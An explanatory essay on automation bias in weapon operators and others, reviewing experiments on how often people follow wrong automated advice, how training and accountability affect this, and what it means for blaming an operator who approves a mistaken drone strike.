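# Automation bias and the blame of weapon operators: excuse or aggravation?

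## What is automation bias, and why does it raise a question about blame?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of checking other available evidence, or even when that evidence contradicts it. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots. It has since become a military concern because software now picks out and labels targets, while a human approves or stops the attack. If the software is wrong and the human goes along with it, civilians may die, and someone then has to decide how much to blame the human.

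Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes a hypothetical drone that patrols an area during an armed conflict, looking for targets of opportunity (targets not scheduled for attack in advance). The drone's software identifies an object as an enemy military vehicle, and the operator receives a request to open fire. The operator approves it, but the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. Coco leaves open what else the operator could have seen. Suppose the operator's screen also carried the drone's video feed, which showed luggage strapped to the roof, and a trained operator could have recognised this as a sign of a civilian car.

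One reaction to this case is that nearly anyone would have done the same. The label came from a system that had presumably been right many times before, and the operator had no wish to kill civilians. The opposite reaction is that catching this error was the operator's job. If the person at the screen approves whatever label appears there, the drone might as well fire on its own. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, did catch such an error in 1983, when he judged that an early-warning system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and held back. His case shows that an operator can distrust a machine under great pressure, but not that most people would.

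### The errors and the tendency behind them

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying test scenarios in highly computerised cockpits. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they defined the bias as the errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot follows a rule of thumb that the machine's cue is good enough, and stops looking. Later writers, including Coco, use the name for the tendency behind the errors. This usage is more convenient for discussing blame, because people are blamed for what they did, and the tendency is a possible explanation of why they did it. Such an explanation can count for or against them.

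A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of pilots in a simulator who shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire because an automated checklist advised it, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The paper's example is a pilot flying on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alarm sounds and he overlooks the mismatch between the altimeter and the flight plan.

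The drone operator who approves the attack on the car makes a commission error. Coco mentions a variant in which the target really is military but the machine fails to detect civilians close by. In that case, the operator would make an omission error by letting the attack go ahead because no warning appeared, even though people are visible on the video feed.

The operator's role in an attack depends on the type of control. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a human's approval to attack, while with a human on the loop, it attacks unless a human stops it. Coco tells the drone story both ways. In the second version, the drone begins its attack on the car, and the operator has the chance to override it but does not. The Patriot, the American air-defence system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, can run in either mode.

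The terms "omission" and "commission" can be confusing in the on-the-loop version. An operator who does not stop the drone has omitted to act, both in ordinary speech and for a lawyer, who looks at whether the human did something or let something happen. Psychologists, however, sort these errors by whether the machine produced a cue. For them, the same failure is closer to a commission error, because the operator went along with a wrong cue that the machine displayed.

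Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine by a person who assumes it is working correctly. An operator who stops watching the video feed halfway through a long patrol is complacent, while one who sees the words "military vehicle" appear on the screen and takes the identification as settled shows automation bias. The two overlap in practice. Coco discusses them together as forms of excessive trust, and Jovchevski and colleagues see an overlap between complacency and cases of bias where the operator never tries to verify the cue.

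One experiment bears on whether either of them is just ordinary slackness. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of work with Kathleen Mosier and others, Skitka describes 80 students who tracked a moving target on a simulated flight display while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, so both groups faced those six without a prompt. The students with the aid missed far more of them. Skitka concluded that the bias is "not the result of a general tendency toward complacency".

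"Complacency" in that sentence means a general inattentiveness that would also have appeared without a machine. The students may still have become complacent about the aid in particular. But the result counts against the idea that biased operators are simply careless, because students doing the same task without the aid noticed nearly all the events.

Either kind of error counts as automation bias only if evidence that the machine was wrong was within reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while his instruments visibly contradict it shows the bias, but he does not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Jovchevski and colleagues make this condition part of the concept, and they consider evidence within reach if a person with the operator's role and expertise could recognise, with reasonable effort, that it contradicts the machine. This excludes evidence that was somewhere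 in the system but that nobody could have found under that workload. The luggage on the roof therefore matters to the drone case, because without it or something like it, the operator would have made a terrible mistake but not shown automation bias.

### Two accounts of why people follow the machine

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick explained the bias as a shortcut that saves mental effort. People tend to put no more thought into a decision than they have to, and accepting a recommendation takes much less than checking the instruments one by one. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the 2000 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributes the bias to limits in how people process information, and that people can show it without believing the machine is more likely to be right. On this account, the drone operator reads the label, takes the question as answered and never properly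 examines the roof.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency to overtrust. A person overtrusts a system when they trust it more than its capabilities warrant. They lack calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Overtrust can come from long good experience with a system or merely from its reputation. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, most participants expected from the start that an automated aid would outperform a human one by a wide margin. An operator who overtrusts the software may well look at the roof, notice the luggage and approve the attack anyway, thinking that the software must have detected something a human eye cannot.

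Skitka's study gives some support to each account. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not. On average they even underrated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. A shortcut therefore explains better than awe of the machine why they followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. But the students who made more commission errors also tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate, and to feel that it relieved them of responsibility for the task. These are correlations among 39 people, from a questionnaire they filled in afterwards, so the beliefs may have been effects of relying on the aid as much as causes.

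Jovchevski and colleagues report how Skitka's group reconciled such findings. In an earlier study where all the relevant data were easy to see, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance. The group's explanation was that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to get. If that is right, which account fits the drone operator depends partly on the layout of the screen. An operator who approves the attack with the luggage in plain view beside the label probably trusts the software too much, but if the video is in a second window that takes some effort to open and study, the operator more likely took the shortcut.

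The important difference for blame is between an operator who did not look at the evidence and one who looked and set it aside. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. It may be hard to establish afterwards which happened. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots in their study, when describing how they had reached their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A drone operator who sincerely says that the vehicle on the video looked military may be reporting what the label led them to expect.

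Word choice can also lead people to prejudge the matter. Alberdi (2009) objects to terms like "over-reliance" because they can betray a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, which leads to remedies, such as more training, that do not address all of the causes. The word "bias" carries a similar risk. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that some philosophers use it for any assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence does not settle them, while others use it for a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Biases in the first sense are neutral and often indispensable. An operator who relies on a usually accurate system has a bias in this neutral sense even when nothing goes wrong. Most of the dispute about blame is over whether the operator has also broken a norm that applies to someone in that role.

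### What the bias could do to blame

A fact about the operator can change the blame for approving the attack in three ways. An excuse removes blame for an act that remains wrong. If the label influenced the operator's judgment in a way that no normal person could have resisted, killing the people in the car would still be wrong, but it would be unfair to blame the operator. Mitigation reduces blame or punishment without removing it, as it might if resisting the label was possible but unusually hard. Aggravation increases blame or punishment for the same act. If instructors had warned the operator about this tendency the week before, and the operator approved the attack without looking at the video, some people would think worse of that operator than of one who had never heard of automation bias.

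Four verdicts on the drone operator are therefore possible:

- No fault. The operator did what a careful person in that seat would have done. This is most plausible if nothing accessible contradicted the label.
- Excused fault. The operator fell short of proper care, but the bias removes the blame.
- Reduced fault. The operator is to blame, though less than an observer who had no machine to rely on and who missed the luggage through plain inattention.
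- Greater fault. The operator is more to blame than that unaided observer, for instance because of having accepted a post whose purpose was to check the machine.

The same question arises for analysts and commanders who approve targets using a decision-support system, which is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for humans who decide. They can make the same kind of mistake as the drone operator. But what they can see and how long they have to look may differ greatly from the drone case, so a verdict on one role does not automatically apply to another.

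The verdict is hard to choose because the same features of the bias suggest both leniency and severity. Coco notes that people become more prone to it the more reliable the machine is, and that a long run of accurate results can produce a false sense of security. An operator who trusted the label may therefore have had years of good experience with the machine, which seems like a reason for leniency. But a human check is only worth having if it catches the rare errors, so an operator who relaxes because errors are rare has given up the part of the job that mattered. Coco also reports that people trust the machine more when they have less to do themselves. Operators usually don't choose how the work is divided, so some of the blame may belong to whoever does.

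## How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

How harshly we should judge the drone operator depends partly on how common the error is. Researchers have measured how often pilots, doctors, students and military cadets make it. The main rates they report range from about 4 per cent to 75 per cent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

Suppose a machine mislabels ten of 100 vehicles, and the person checking the labels accepts five of those ten. That person followed wrong advice in 5 per cent of all cases, but in 50 per cent of the cases where the machine was wrong. The second rate is the better measure of how well the person checks. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which considers only cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers in those cases to which the user then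 switched. This leaves out people who would have made the same mistake alone.

### Pilots, students and doctors

One of the first measurements came from the simulated engine fire, which Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, against 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. The second figure matters as much as the first, because those pilots made the error with no automation to mislead them.

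The gauge experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 used students, so the habits of professional pilots cannot explain why the participants with the aid did worse.

Many of the later figures come from medicine. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each judged 20 images alone, then judged them again after a two-week break with an AI model's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, a person who had been right alone was wrong when the AI was also wrong. In 29 others, the AI's estimate corrected a mistake.

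The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors, because someone who judges the same image twice without advice may give estimates on different sides of the threshold. Overall, the AI reduced the participants' average error.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect by looking at wrong advice separately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes their study, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced,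 the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* reports a similar drop in accuracy among pathologists classifying liver cancers. On the easier slides they were right 91.7 per cent of the time unaided, but only 65.4 per cent when the AI model assisting them was wrong. On the hardest slides the figures were 76 and 31 per cent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's influence, because the unaided figures cover all the slides, and the slides that mislead the model may also confuse people.

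Some studies find a weaker effect. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. It also cites research on electronic prescribing in which wrong alerts increased prescribing errors. The bias also occurs with newer software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomised trial that found it in physicians who used a large language model for diagnosis.

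### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a task in which a wrong answer could mean killing civilians. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

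The robot contradicted the participant in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right, so its opinions were no guide to the right answer. Participants did not know this, although the robot told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. The first experiment used a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected onto a screen, and the second took place online.

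| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of the first identification | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants were usually right the first time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong, and changing their answers to match made them less accurate. The online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid.

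These results are alarming, but they don't show that two-thirds of drone operators would defer to a wrong label, because the rates cover every disagreement, including those where the robot was right. Participants also couldn't look at the marked photograph again, so their only evidence against the robot was their memory of a symbol they had seen only briefly. A doubtful memory is a weak example of the accessible evidence that automation bias requires, whereas the drone operator could still look at the luggage on the roof.

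Giving way can even be reasonable in a task like this. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is the one who is right is

*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)].

This is more than one half whenever *r* is greater than *p*, so anyone who thinks the robot is better at the task should switch. On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly without having seen its accuracy tested.

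Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Still, one finding bears on the drone case. Participants deferred to the machine less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. The researchers suggest that wrong recommendations to harm may mislead people less easily than wrong recommendations to hold back.

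### Identifying aircraft

Two experiments on aircraft identification come closer to the operator's situation, because participants could sometimes see that the advice was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, each person had to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing and training.

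People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure covers good and bad advice from both human analysts and the AI, so it measures openness to advice more than automation bias. The participants also had little skill at telling the aircraft apart, so they had little to lose by listening to someone else. In practice they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, which is barely better than guessing.

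In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in rounds with AI advice and easier images, where participants could have verified the answer by eye. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

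Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. When the researchers looked at these alone and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates rose to 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Even these rates probably understate how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a right answer. Judging by the trial counts, they seem to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. Including them would lower the public's rate more, because the public made more mistakes of their own.

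It is not clear why the cadets did better. They were more skilled at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice aircraft right against 52 per cent for the public. They also knew more about AI, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. The researchers suggest that military education may be responsible, but the study had no group of cadets without that education.

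Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But their participants were cadets, who are not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The researchers leave non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers to future work, so there is still very little evidence about the people who approve targets.

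### What makes the error more likely

Experiments support Coco's point that people become more prone to the bias as the machine gets more reliable. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that participants made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

An army can do less harm with a more accurate machine even if the operator catches fewer of its errors. If a machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its operator catches eight out of ten errors, 2 per cent of cases end badly. If another machine is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and its operator catches none of the errors, 1 per cent end badly. However, the operator of the more accurate machine no longer contributes anything to safety.

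Automation bias also depends on how the machine presents its output. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that the bias increases when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis, and when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. A drone that outlines a vehicle on the screen leaves the operator to decide what it is, whereas one that displays "military vehicle" and requests permission to fire has already classified it, so an operator who disagrees has to overrule the machine.

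Parasuraman and Manzey also list workload and time limits among the factors, but the evidence on time limits is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In their own study, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The number of right answers that turned wrong was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown.

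However, the errors were larger under the countdown. In those 19 cases, participants' estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases. Across all the images, participants gave significantly more weight to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of pathology, also found greater reliance under time pressure. For a decision whether to fire, the frequency of errors matters more than their size, and 38 errors are too few to rule out an effect of the countdown on frequency.

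Automation bias also occurs when the workload is light. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan for cancer.

People also follow machines more when they are unsure of themselves. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who switched had rated it at 49. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who misidentified every practice aircraft later switched their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who identified them all correctly. Harder images raised the rate of switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

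Expertise protects people less reliably than one might expect. It helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced of them misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Knowledge of AI has an uneven effect too. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answers on the AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. But these rates again include changes made on good advice, so the people in the middle did not necessarily make the most mistakes.

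### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite error. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when there is good evidence that the machine does better. It often sets in after people have seen the machine fail. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) warned participants that its AI, which was right 85 per cent of the time, might miss images that look easy to a human, so that a single bad recommendation would not destroy their trust in it.

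Rosbach's pathologists crossed the 25 per cent threshold to side with the AI in only 67 of their 560 assisted estimates. The researchers concluded that automation bias may not be the main bias in AI-assisted medical decisions.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias among both cadets and the public, at about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to take at face value because they counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so they counted aversion in nearly nine in ten of those. Many of these participants must have agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

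A low rate of automation bias is therefore not enough to show that someone uses a machine well, since a person who ignored everything it displayed would never make a commission error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In an attack, under-reliance can be as deadly as over-reliance, because an operator who dismisses a correct warning that a vehicle is civilian may kill the same people as one who accepts a label that wrongly identifies it as military.

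### From a group's rate to one person

Even a perfectly measured rate would not establish what a particular operator could have done. Suppose that the two groups of pilots in the engine fire were alike except for their checklists. Then about 25 in every 100 pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even with the traditional checklist. Of the 75 in 100 who did so with the automated one, at least 50 must have done so because of it, while up to 25 might have made the error regardless, but nobody can tell from the percentages which pilots erred because of the automated checklist.

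The results are even less informative about whether a pilot could have resisted. A quarter of those with the automated checklist did not shut down the wrong engine, so resisting was possible for them. The others may have had the same ability and failed to use it, or they may have been more tired or less familiar with the instruments. Even if every pilot had shut down the wrong engine, resisting might still have been possible, because they might not have tried.

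Averages can also hide large differences between people. When students gave way in 58 per cent of disagreements, each might have given way slightly more than half of the time, or some might have always done so and others never. A group with the same average could include both an operator who nearly always checks but failed to once and one who never checks, and their positions are different. Judging either of them would require knowing what was on the screen, how long they had to look at it and how they had handled earlier cases. The experiments cannot settle the moral question of whether the group's rate should count in an operator's favour at all.

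The laboratory differs from the battlefield in other ways, and it is hard to tell whether they raise or lower the rate. No one dies if a participant misidentifies an aircraft. Holbrook's online participants received $4.50, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course. People might check more carefully if lives depended on it, or fear and exhaustion might make them rely on the machine even more.

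Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it would be in a system an army considered fit for use. It made up about half of the advice in the aircraft task and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study. If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, an operator who has seen hundreds of correct labels in a row may be more likely to accept the next wrong one than the participants in these experiments were.

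## Can training, warnings or accountability make operators resist it?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This gives little support to the assumption, common among people who blame the drone operator for accepting the label, that a well-trained operator would have noticed the luggage.

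But in several experiments, training made errors rarer without eliminating them. How much it helped depended on the kind of training and the kind of error.

### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment with the simulated flight display, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. As in the first experiment, the students knew that only the aid could be wrong.

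The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. They told a third group that they must check too, and also explained that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and showed how to avoid these errors.

| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
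| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with an explanation of the bias | 2.59 |

The explanation worked. The difference between the first and third groups was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a short lesson. The order to check had no statistically significant effect by itself, nor did the word "Verify", which half of the students saw next to every instruction. Even the students who had learned about the bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they would have remembered months later.

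None of the training reduced omission errors. The published account of the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same difference between error types. One plausible reason is that an instruction on the screen reminds people to check it, while a silent aid gives no reminder.

Ordering operators to check an automated aid may achieve little. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They explicitly warned the students to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of 42 students followed it. Only one of the 14 students who worked without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

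The computer logs showed that 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to detect the aid's error, but had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. The researchers suspected that these 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation right after a wrong diagnosis from the aid and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because 73 of the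 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall what they had checked.

So the drone operator may obey an order to verify by opening the video feed and still not notice the luggage. That operator has looked at the evidence, unlike one who never opened the feed, but has not knowingly disregarded it.

### Letting people experience failures

The second spacecraft experiment also found that students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if the aid had already given them one. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students (under 5 per cent) followed it. Of the other 44, who had seen only correct diagnoses until then, 9 (about 20 per cent) did.

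The early failure also had a lasting effect on how the students worked, though "lasting" here means two hours at most. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent in the group without the early failure. The two students who erred despite the early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses since, while none of the 22 who had seen only five made the error. This might mean that the protection fades, or it might be chance.

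The protection is also narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used an earlier version of the same simulation with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two out of ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid correctly detected nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80 per cent failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is too large to put down easily to chance.

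At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis. This time the training made no difference, and 74 per cent of all the students followed it. By then, every student had experienced at least two faults that the aid missed. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but apparently not that the diagnoses could be wrong.

Practice with one type of automation failure does not seem to prepare people for another. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. If the same is true of targeting, a drone operator who has practised with software that overlooks bystanders may still accept a wrong "military vehicle" label, so training would need to include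 both types of failure.

When the aid missed a second fault, the students who had received only a warning did nearly as well as the others, and 22 per cent of them failed to notice it. They had learned from the first miss what they had not learned from the warning. Nobody is harmed when this happens in a simulated spacecraft, but a drone operator who learns the same lesson on the job may kill civilians. This is a good reason to stage the first failure in a simulator.

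### Making people answer for their decisions

In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability helped people resist automation bias only when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. A commander who mainly asks how many targets an analyst got through in a day therefore can't expect much improvement in accuracy, and may even encourage the analyst to skip checks.

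The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can add little. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

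Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that most accountability research has examined how people deal with each other rather than with machines. The studies also provide little evidence about the threat of punishment after a disaster. An operator who expects an inquiry only if civilians die may think one unlikely by the hundredth uneventful approval.

### Explaining the machine's advice

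Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation can make errors seem understandable, and so easier to forgive, without helping people catch them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written explanations made people less likely to make mistakes when the AI was right, but this may only mean that the explanations were persuasive.

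*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI's correct advice and how often they rejected its wrong advice. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants followed about 68 per cent of the correct advice with the plainest of four displays and 77 per cent with the richest. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from about 44 per cent to 36 per cent, but this drop was too small to be statistically reliable. The richer display may therefore not have made people worse at catching errors, but there was no sign that it made them better. It made them agree with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right.

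### Crews and experts

Armed forces often have more than one person approve an attack. If two people each miss half of a machine's errors, and do so independently, only a quarter of the errors get past both. In Skitka's experiment, however, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

The design may have been partly responsible. The co-pilots had to work through multiplication problems while they monitored the display, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second person with nothing else to do might help more. But there are reasons to expect people to rely on each other. Skitka cites a study in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Skitka also mentions a parallel study of professional pilots, in which the bias persisted in two-person crews, though the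 study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Adding a second machine may not solve the problem either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of AI. When a team had the wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team did not follow correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

In medicine, expertise generally helps people recognise when the machine is wrong. In the mammogram study, though, most of the benefit came only with long experience, and moderately experienced readers still got just 24.8 per cent right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, reports that a higher level of training cut the odds of being misled by about 91 per cent. But there were only 20 residents, who read written case descriptions instead of scans, and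 the researchers say the result should be checked in larger studies.

Expertise can both help and hurt, as with the experienced pilots who made more omission errors in 1998. Over years of flying, pilots learn to read the instruments, but they also learn that the alarms nearly always work.

People who are good at a task are also not always good at using a machine for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at deciding when to take the AI's advice. Some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak ones accepted bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's answer, without reasons, were wrong in 20.6 per cent of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13.4 per cent for participants recruited online.

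### What armed forces know about their own training

Little public evidence shows what armed forces teach operators about automation bias, and even less shows whether that training works. Coco attributes the Patriot crew's decision to trust their system in 2003 partly to a lack of proper training. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which training would have changed the decision.

The West Point study can't show whether military education was what helped the cadets. If the study was the first of its kind, armed forces had no earlier experiment on their own people to base their training on.

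The spacecraft studies are the most encouraging, but they may overstate how much training can help an operator in a war. Participants spent hours learning the system, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In war, by contrast, a sign such as luggage on a vehicle's roof is ambiguous, and an enemy may deliberately make military vehicles look civilian.

An armed force could easily design a better test. It could train some operators with staged failures and others with a briefing, then insert a few wrong labels into their simulator sessions six months later. It would have to count both the wrong labels they accepted and the correct ones they rejected, because training can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

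### The cost of distrust

Suppose a system labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 20 of them wrong. An operator who accepts every label makes 20 mistakes. After training, the operator catches half of the wrong labels but, being more suspicious, also rejects 2 per cent of the correct ones. That leaves 10 of the old mistakes and adds about 20 new ones, so the training has raised the total to about 30. It would have lowered the total only if the operator had rejected fewer than about 1 per cent of the correct labels.

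In general, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and training leads the operator to catch a share *c* of these while rejecting a share *f* of the correct ones, the number of mistakes falls only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

This condition gets harder to meet as the machine gets more accurate. People's natural scepticism also isn't very selective. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

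Good training would teach people to check the machine instead of simply doubting it. The students who had experienced an early failure in the second spacecraft experiment seem to have learned this. They looked at more readings without taking significantly longer. But they had readings that could show whether the machine was right. An operator with only a blurred image and ten seconds may have little to check, and distrust can then only lead them to go against the label more often.

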